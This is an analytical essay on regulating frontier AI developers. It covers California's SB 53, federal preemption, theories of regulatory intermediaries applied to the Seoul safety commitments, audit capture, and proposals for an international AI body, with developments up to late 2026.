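In California, penalties under consumer law could exceed those under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, as The Criterion AI's *California AG AI accountability unit* notes, and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place.

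### The incentive to promise less

Both routes give a company a reason to write a weaker framework. If a draft promises four weeks of outside tests before every release, a lawyer will probably suggest saying instead that the company "aims to conduct appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to breach. Stelling and colleagues would give the vaguer wording a lower score, but a low score harms the company less than a lawsuit does.

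Companies have weakened their frameworks, but the law may not be the reason. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and cited competition as the main reason. OpenAI loosened its own rules in April 2025, before SB 53 had passed. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex does give companies a reason to write less specific safeguards, since it arose because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers the law's minimum very low because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed.

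A company cannot avoid the state laws by refusing to sign a commitment or by leaving a required subject out of its framework. Some published frameworks have no capability thresholds, but SB 53 requires the companies it covers to describe theirs. A company subject only to consumer law could publish no framework at all. But SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach to each subject, and a company can accurately describe a weak approach. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make. If the state asks for specific tests and limits, vague wording will protect companies less.

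The other main response is to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them. Under the Illinois bill, a developer must publish a summary of its audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer.

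An auditor who has to confirm that a company carried out "appropriate testing" could report that the framework is too vague to audit, which would put some pressure on the company to be specific. But the auditor checks only whether the company complied with its own framework, so a clear but lenient framework would pass. California lawmakers want to go further and place independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

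### The fight over federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption. Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. The three laws give this argument some support, since a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. But a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the laws require nearly the same frameworks.

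In 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed another attempt, in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). Trump then signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. States that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money, Government Technology reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later.

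An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though the loss of broadband money could deter a state from passing one. An act of Congress would be a more serious threat. In 2025 Trump urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard, and the order called for a proposal for a national law overriding state laws, but the House still had no consensus on AI legislation in September 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended SB 53 as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

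SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows California to let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. New York has a similar option. If Congress overrode the three laws without replacing them, a developer could stop publishing its framework, and a state would have to rely mainly on general consumer law to enforce any remaining promises.

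## What theories of indirect regulation say about the AI pledges

When AI companies made their pledges at Seoul, no intermediary was appointed to hold the companies to them. US state laws have since given that role to attorneys general and, in Illinois, to auditors as well. Two related theories from political science, both older than the AI pledges, describe what such intermediaries contribute, when rule-makers use them and how they fail.

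### Regulator, intermediary and target

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary, which works with the regulator, formally or informally, to change the target's behaviour. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors for imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who monitor the imports.

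Regulators use intermediaries to get what they lack. An intermediary may have staff on the ground and access to the target, or know the industry better. It may be independent enough for people to trust its findings, or have more legitimacy with the target than the regulator. Intermediaries explain vague rules, monitor conduct, settle disputes and sometimes punish, for instance by withdrawing a product label. They can also tell the regulator which rules do not work.

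A regulator can rely on intermediaries it has not appointed. For example, it may require companies to publish information because it expects campaign groups to read the information and put pressure on the companies.

Any of these parties can dominate another, which is called capture. In the familiar case, an industry dominates its regulator. But an industry can also dominate the intermediary, especially if it pays for the checks and can switch to a more lenient intermediary. Accredited private auditors had certified a factory in Karachi shortly before a fire there in 2012.

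Intermediaries can also dominate a regulator that depends on their knowledge. Auditors gain from rules that require more audits, and inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs less. Finally, a regulator can dominate an intermediary, or set one up mainly to give the appearance of action.

### Hard and soft control

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, study how a rule-maker, which they call the governor, gets a third party to help. A governor has hard control if it can both grant authority and take it away. Otherwise it must rely on soft methods such as persuasion, money and public endorsement. *Orchestration* (2015), a book chapter that sets out the theory, combines this distinction with another, whether the governor deals with the target directly:

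| | Hard control | Soft control |
|---|---|---|
| Directly with the target | Hierarchy | Collaboration |
| Through a third party | Delegation | Orchestration |

A supervisor governs by hierarchy when it orders a bank to raise capital. A government delegates when it hires a military contractor, since it can end the contract. Orchestration means enlisting a willing third party to pursue a shared goal and supporting its work. *Orchestration by design* (Viola 2015) gives the example of the G20 governments asking the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to assess whether their economic policies were compatible. The IMF was free to decline. In collaboration, the governing body asks the parties it wants to influence to act themselves, as when G20 leaders agreed to stimulate their own economies after the 2008 crisis.

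Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways. A governor that delegates can choose the most capable agent, but the agent may neglect the job when it isn't monitored. A governor that orchestrates has to choose partners that share its goals, and they may lack the ability to achieve them. In Kosovo after the war, for example, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation but achieved little, because people on every side of the ethnic divide despised them for refusing to take sides.

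Governors orchestrate under fairly specific conditions. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of the same book, mentions six hypotheses about this, and Viola applies them to the G20. Orchestration should be more likely when:

- the governor cannot do the job itself
- suitable intermediaries exist
- others in the field look to the governor for leadership
- the governor has an open and enterprising culture
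- its member states have different goals
- those states do not supervise it closely

The G20 met four of these conditions. It has no staff or legal powers, there were plenty of financial bodies to enlist, and after 2008 they looked to it for direction. Its members all wanted some financial regulation but disagreed about how much. The condition about culture is hard to apply to a body with no staff. The G20 did not meet the condition about supervision, because it consists of its member states and they control it completely, yet it orchestrates anyway. Viola argues that orchestration let these states influence financial regulation without giving power to a stronger institution. That explanation is convincing for the G20, but it makes the hypothesis about supervision doubtful as a general rule.

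### The cases compared

In the table below, each arrangement's type depends on how much control the rule-maker has over the intermediary, or over the target if there is no intermediary. The four types don't cover the main power that anyone in the arrangement has over the target, so the last column lists it.

| Case | Rule-maker | Intermediary | Target | Type | Power over the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
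| Basel III | Basel Committee | National authorities | Banks | Orchestration | Law |
| Basel peer reviews | Basel Committee | Assessors from other members | National authorities | Collaboration | Public grade |
| FX Global Code | GFXC | Central banks, the FCA, trading platforms | Firms that trade currencies | Collaboration and orchestration | Loss of business, and conduct rules for staff in the UK |
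| Equator Principles | IFC and signatory banks | Signatory banks and their consultants | Companies that build projects | Orchestration | Loan contract |
| OECD Guidelines | Adhering governments | National Contact Points | Multinational companies | Delegation | Published findings |
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House and companies | None | The same companies | Collaboration | Publicity |
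| G7 code of conduct | G7 governments | OECD, which publishes companies' reports | AI developers | Orchestration | Publicity |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, with the UK and South Korea as hosts | None appointed | The same companies | Collaboration | Publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | White House and six companies | Auditors that the companies hire | The same companies | Collaboration, with delegation by the companies to auditors | Publicity, and government powers unrelated to the accord |
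| Paris Call | Governments and companies | National authorities, where they exist | AI developers | Collaboration | Publicity |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU lawmakers, and experts for the Code | AI Office | Model providers | Delegation | Law |
| US state laws | Legislatures, and each company for its own framework | Attorneys general, and auditors in Illinois | Large AI developers | Delegation | Law |

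Some of these codings are debatable. The Basel peer reviews count as collaboration because the members check one another. The IFC does not run the Equator Principles, so someone could equally call them self-regulation by banks.

How one codes Basel III depends on where one starts the regulatory chain. Viola starts with the G20, which makes the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) intermediaries. Jordana (2017), in *Transgovernmental Networks as Regulatory Intermediaries*, treats both bodies as global regulators and networks of officials as the intermediaries between them and national regulators. Jordana adds that these roles overlap, because some network members are national regulators that also take part directly in the global bodies. That may be an advantage for Basel III, because a national authority that helped to write a standard understands it and has less excuse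 for ignoring it.

The last two columns do not match well. The Basel Committee has only soft control over national authorities, but those authorities can restrict a bank's business or close it. The OECD's rules legally require governments to set up National Contact Points, yet these offices can do little to a company except publish a statement about it. The intermediary's power over the target is a better guide to whether a company will face consequences than the governor's power over the intermediary.

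### Was Seoul orchestration?

The AI pledges probably don't count as indirect regulation, because the British and South Korean governments addressed the developers directly, without appointing an intermediary to influence them. Viola classes the G20 leaders' joint stimulus as collaboration because it also addressed its targets without an intermediary.

The signers promised to publish their safety frameworks, and METR and several campaign groups compared those frameworks on their own initiative. The hosts arguably expected outsiders to do this checking, and the groups fit the definition of an informal intermediary. But an orchestrator supports its intermediaries, and the Seoul text gave these groups no endorsement and no right of access to the companies.

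The hosts met some of the conditions for orchestration. They had no legal power over most of the companies, and governments disagreed about what to do, since China did not join the ministerial statement. But the hosts lacked an obvious intermediary. Britain's AI Safety Institute already existed but was still struggling to get early access to developers' models.

But governors can build an intermediary where none exists, so the lack of one does not fully explain the choice. The G20 built the FSB from an earlier forum with a small staff, giving it more members, a stronger mandate and, later, legal personality. The Seoul hosts could have tried something similar with the British institute, though the companies might then have refused to sign.

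Suitable bodies are now more common, but few have the necessary powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found an AI safety institute or equivalent body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions. None of the eleven is responsible for monitoring breaches of its jurisdiction's AI prohibitions. Only nine of the 144 bodies with some role in governing AI were dedicated AI regulators. The study suggests that the institutes' mandates would have to change for their findings to have consequences, since governments set up the institutes to measure and advise.

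### One company in all three roles

Under the Seoul commitments, a developer sets its own limits and checks its own models against them, so it is the rule-maker, the intermediary and the target.

Overlapping roles are fairly common. In Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, an industry association makes rules for its own members. But the association's interests can differ from those of any one member. If one company has a bad accident, the others suffer too, so the association has a reason to be strict with each member. A developer that applies its own safety framework, by contrast, has to be strict with itself.

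Early modern states had a similar problem when they relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes. As Abbott, Genschel and colleagues recount, the notables did a poor job of collecting the taxes they themselves owed. States lost that revenue, and other taxpayers became less willing to pay because the system looked unfair. States solved the problem by using paid officials under strict control.

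The record of the companies that signed at Seoul looks rather similar. Twelve of the 20 published a framework, which takes little effort, but only six included conditions for halting both development and deployment, which could be very expensive. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its general promise to stop was that less careful competitors would carry on, much as a taxpayer might object to paying when the notables did not.

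### Competence and control

Governments leave so much to the developers partly because the developers know the most about their models. Later work on indirect governance treats this as a general problem, which Rittberger (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, calls an "inherent feature" of governing through others. A very competent intermediary is hard to control because the governor needs it and cannot easily replace it, but tight control can destroy what made the intermediary useful. For example, few people will believe that a central bank will keep inflation low if politicians can overrule it at any time.

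Helping an intermediary become more competent can also weaken the governor's control. After the EU created its single market in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks grow so that foreign rivals could not take them over. The banks became less dependent on their home markets and less loyal to their governments. In the early 2010s, many lobbied to move bank supervision from the national to the European level.

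The Basel Committee faced this dilemma over banks' internal risk models. The banks had the data and expertise, but with the 2017 reforms the Committee gave up some of that expertise for more control.

Most of the new intermediaries in AI have either competence or control, but not both. METR knows a lot about frontier models but can examine a company's models only if invited. A state attorney general can subpoena a company but has to find people who understand the answers. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both because it can demand access to a model, but it may have too few technical staff to use that access well.

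Companies that rent out computing power could also act as intermediaries. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US should require these companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must do with their customers to prevent money laundering. Others have suggested that the computing companies could also keep records, verify developers' claims and help enforce rules.

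Companies that rent out computing power have unusually good access to AI developers' activities, because developers train and run their models on rented machines. They would be less useful for checking models that anyone can download and run elsewhere, as *Beyond Training* points out. They are also not very independent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also signed the pledges at Seoul as developers, so they would sometimes be checking their competitors or themselves.

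### Monitoring and capture in practice

If nobody appoints a monitor or gives it access, checks will probably be patchy and rely on public documents. This happened after the Seoul summit, when outside groups could assess the companies' documents but not their tests.

The White House accord gives the auditors a formal role but also creates a clear risk of capture. In *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress the importance of who selects the intermediary. A governor would normally have hard control over an intermediary through the power to grant and withdraw its authority. Under the accord, the target, here the company, holds that power because it selects its own auditor and can presumably replace one that is too critical.

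Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal describe several ways to reduce this risk, including accreditation, a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, and the auditor's concern for its reputation. The accord's text requires neither accreditation nor rotation. Illinois does bar auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

A different problem could arise if only a few firms can audit a frontier model, because a state may then have to keep using an auditor it finds careless. Governments likewise seldom cancel weapons contracts, even when the work is late and over budget, because changing supplier is expensive and embarrassing. No company has completed an audit under the accord, so it is too early to know whether either problem will occur.

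The accord's other intermediary is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group through which the companies will communicate with the government's task force. Industries often set up friendly intermediaries like this, which may do enough of what the regulator wants to head off stricter rules and also give the industry a way to influence the regulator. The Forum could still help officials, since it can collect technical information from all its members at once.

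The evidence from banking is mixed. The US dispute over the final parts of Basel III is weak evidence of capture, because some officials had their own objections to the stricter plans. The Basel peer reviews are a better test of capture, since the assessors had a reason to be lenient with colleagues but still gave the EU a failing grade.

Competition may explain this, since lax EU rules put the assessors' own banks at a disadvantage. Capture is also harder when several parties watch one another, as the Committee's members do. The AI pledges have no provision for competitors to check one another, although a rival developer would have the expertise and the motive to do this. It would also have a motive to exaggerate problems, and companies would be reluctant to show it their secrets.

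### Compliance without an intermediary

Some companies have kept their promises even though nobody could force them to. Most Seoul signers published a framework, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 although no outsider was responsible for enforcing its rule on critical risks. A strong intermediary also does not guarantee compliance, since the largest banks have made slow progress on the Basel Committee's risk data principles.

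The two theories explain these cases poorly because they are mainly about the relationship between a governor and its helpers. Companies may comply because they expect a law, want to attract staff or customers, or fear an accident. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in was probably a stronger incentive than anything it had signed. A company may stop complying when such motives fade, but its conduct still has some value until then.

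Abbott, Genschel and colleagues suggest comparing orchestration with having no governance at all when a governor could not have delegated the task. Even a fairly ineffective version may then be the best available. The same comparison seems reasonable for collaboration at Seoul. By that standard, the published frameworks are a gain unless the companies would have written them anyway.

The regulator–intermediary–target model is also limited because it deals mainly with what happens after a regulator has adopted a rule. This is no problem for most of the finance cases, since the Basel Committee had settled on 4.5 percent before any supervisor applied it. But the Seoul signers never agreed on a common threshold for dangerous models, so even a capable and independent intermediary would have had no shared rule to apply.

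## Proposals to address AI safety standards to governments

Under several proposals, governments would agree on common risk limits for AI models and apply them to developers in their own countries, much as bank supervisors apply Basel III.

The most detailed proposal came out in August 2023, nine months before the Seoul commitments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave the regulation of companies to national authorities. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which later signed the Seoul commitments.

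### Certifying countries

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies, then assess whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The Basel peer reviews do not test enforcement, so the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer model. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and checks whether authorities enforce their own rules.

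Members would ban products that contain AI from countries without a certificate, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. If US regulators find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can stop its airlines from operating in the US.

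Trager and colleagues sketch one standard that the IAIO could adopt. Each country would require licences to develop and release large models, to run a company that trains them, and to operate a large data centre. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The example threshold for models is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. They expected to adjust it as algorithms improved.

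### One country passes and another fails

Suppose countries A and B each have one large AI developer. Each developer sells $10 billion of services a year, $8 billion of it abroad.

Suppose Country A passes a licensing law and hires inspectors, and the IAIO certifies the country. A year later, a developer there releases a model without a required test. The IAIO cannot fine the developer, but Country A's regulator can. If the regulator ignores the breach, the country could lose its certificate. That would hurt every AI company there, so the other companies have a reason to want the regulator to act.

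Country B passes the same law but never inspects anyone, so the IAIO refuses to certify it. Members stop buying from B's developer. A carmaker in A that uses the developer's model must replace it before selling its cars in member countries. If members account for a tenth of the developer's foreign sales, the developer loses $800 million a year, and B may accept the loss. If they account for three quarters, the developer loses $6 billion a year and will probably lobby B's government for stricter enforcement.

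Country B could then hire inspectors or ask the IAIO to monitor the developer on its behalf. The second option is meant for countries that cannot afford a specialised regulator. Country B would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The example also shows some weaknesses. B's developer may have been more careful than A's, but it still loses its customers because the certificate covers the country. Border controls also work better on aircraft than on software, since people in A could download an open model from B. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect that export controls would have to evolve.

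Members might also be tempted to keep buying from B and leave the punishment to others. To prevent this, the IAIO could make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of each member's certificate. A member would then need to take political action to avoid enforcing them. The authors warn that if a large market left, others might follow and the stricter arrangement could collapse.

The restrictions would also have to comply with trade law. World Trade Organization agreements allow exceptions for safety and national security, but a panel might ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. According to the proposal, effective controls based on an agreed standard would probably pass.

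The evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. They also report that compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

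### Boards modelled on the FSB

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board inspired by financial regulation, alongside a scientific panel and a monitoring system similar to arms control. Ian Bremmer heads the consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection AI at the time, and the company later signed the Seoul commitments. According to GZERO Media, Bremmer's media company, the board would "manage the disruptive forces of AI" as financial authorities manage monetary policy.

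Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) compares this task to the work of the FSB and the International Monetary Fund, which try to spot threats to the financial system early without stifling growth. Such a board could respond to new dangers that a written standard does not cover. But the FSB relies mostly on peer pressure, so a board that copied it would have less power over a reluctant country than the IAIO, which would be backed by trade restrictions.

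The board's membership would also differ from the FSB's, whose member jurisdictions send public officials. Bremmer described the board as a group of "both national and technology" participants, according to GZERO Media. That mix would make the board more like the committee behind the FX Global Code. Companies would bring expertise that governments lack, but they would also help decide how strictly governments treat them.

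Eurasia Group's paper describes financial governance as operating "largely above normal politics". This seems too optimistic, given how US politics has shaped the final parts of Basel III.

A May 2026 commentary in Fortune also argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, but proposes following the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It argues that states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The FATF model would put more pressure on countries than the Financial Stability Board (FSB) model, because the FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

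The FSB itself has started to address governments about AI. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the cyber risks from frontier models. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarises the letter as calling on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". Finance ministries and central banks can tell banks to prepare for these risks, but they generally have no authority over the companies that release the models.

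### Which governments could apply a standard?

This is the main objection to all these proposals. A government can accept an international standard, but it needs a regulator with legal power over developers to apply it. Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI countries would have such regulators, and expected them to combine licensing with legal liability. That has happened only in part:

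| Jurisdiction | Legal power over developers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office can demand information and test models, and the Commission can fine companies or restrict models | Companies propose their own risk limits |
| China | Since 2023, many public generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities | The rules focus on public services and their content, less on training |
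| South Korea | A general AI law has applied since January 2026 | Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |
| US states | Attorneys general in California, and from January in New York and Illinois, can seek penalties | They enforce each company's own framework |
| US federal government | It has used export controls to force a company to withdraw models | No agency has a general mandate from Congress to set safety rules for developers |
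| UK | No dedicated AI law | The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation |

None of these jurisdictions requires a licence to train a frontier model. The lack of a licence requirement matters most in the US, where 11 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters. California could supply much of the oversight that a certificate requires, but the federal government controls foreign trade.

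Supporters of an international standard can reasonably argue that the 20 Seoul signers come from only six countries, so a handful of capable regulators could apply the standard to most of them. The prospect of losing trade would also give governments a reason to create a regulator. But some government has to be the first to require a certificate, and the certificate is worth little until several large markets require it.

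### Slow, diluted or rejected

International standards take time to negotiate and longer to reach national law. Trager and colleagues argue that negotiations can be quick, noting that 52 governments negotiated the convention behind ICAO in about a month in 1944. They wanted governments to agree on the structure of an AI body, the IAIO, within six months of a summit. But the aviation convention took effect only in 1947, and the IAIO still does not exist three years after the first AI summit. A legislature could save time later by letting its regulator update technical rules without a new law for each version of the standard.

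Companies could also get governments to weaken a standard during transposition into national law, as US banks have tried to do with Basel III. Certification would make this riskier for a government than it is under Basel, where a poor grade carries no penalty. But the higher stakes could also make assessors more lenient. The officials who gave the EU a failing grade in 2014 knew that the grade would not cut off European banks, and they might have hesitated otherwise.

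The most serious difficulty is that powerful states may refuse to take part. The commentary in Fortune argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China and other major AI powers accept a comparable commitment. Trager and colleagues add that states may suspect one another of using inspections to steal technical secrets. They propose that each country's own regulator inspect its companies, so that most secrets stay within the country. The people who write the standards would still need to know a good deal about the latest models, and Trager and colleagues do not think safeguards for confidential information would fully solve this problem.

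A smaller group of friendly countries could start without the others. Its members would trust one another more and could agree sooner. But a group without the US would have to either ban American models that its own companies use every day or exempt them and give up most of its influence.

Governments could also let company pledges operate first and then base the standard on them, as the EU Code and California's law drew on the companies' safety frameworks. The pledges list subjects a standard could cover, but governments would still have to negotiate the limits themselves.

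### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

Governments are discussing AI safety in several places, but none of the three main efforts has yet produced rules that a regulator could apply to a developer:

| Effort | Would it bind states? | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Politically, if the two governments agree on terms | No |
| UN framework | Member states would agree to it, but its legal force is undecided | Probably only through national law |
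| Manchester Compact | G20 governments would agree to it, but its legal form is undecided | Only if governments turn it into national law |

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. That month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News). China's account of the talks also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

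Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

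The military understanding would do little to advance the kind of standard that Trager and colleagues propose, which covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that national AI laws often leave out military systems too. But regular contact could help the two countries discuss civilian models later.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Member states could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

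According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable. He repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but described the wider framework only as multilateral. A year gives the UN's members very little time to agree on even a nonbinding text with real oversight.

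The UK's plan is the closest of the three to a standard for regulators. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

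Burnham called on nations to agree on these guardrails, and separately asked companies to be transparent. Companies would have to do much of the work, so governments would need to pass the duties on to them. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute may find the first guardrail especially hard to turn into a test, since it has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

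Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact also needs the support of the US and China. Both are in the G20, so Britain will at least be able to negotiate with them there. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Even if the G20 agrees on the compact in 2027, Parliament would probably still have to pass a law before a British regulator could enforce it against Google DeepMind in London.
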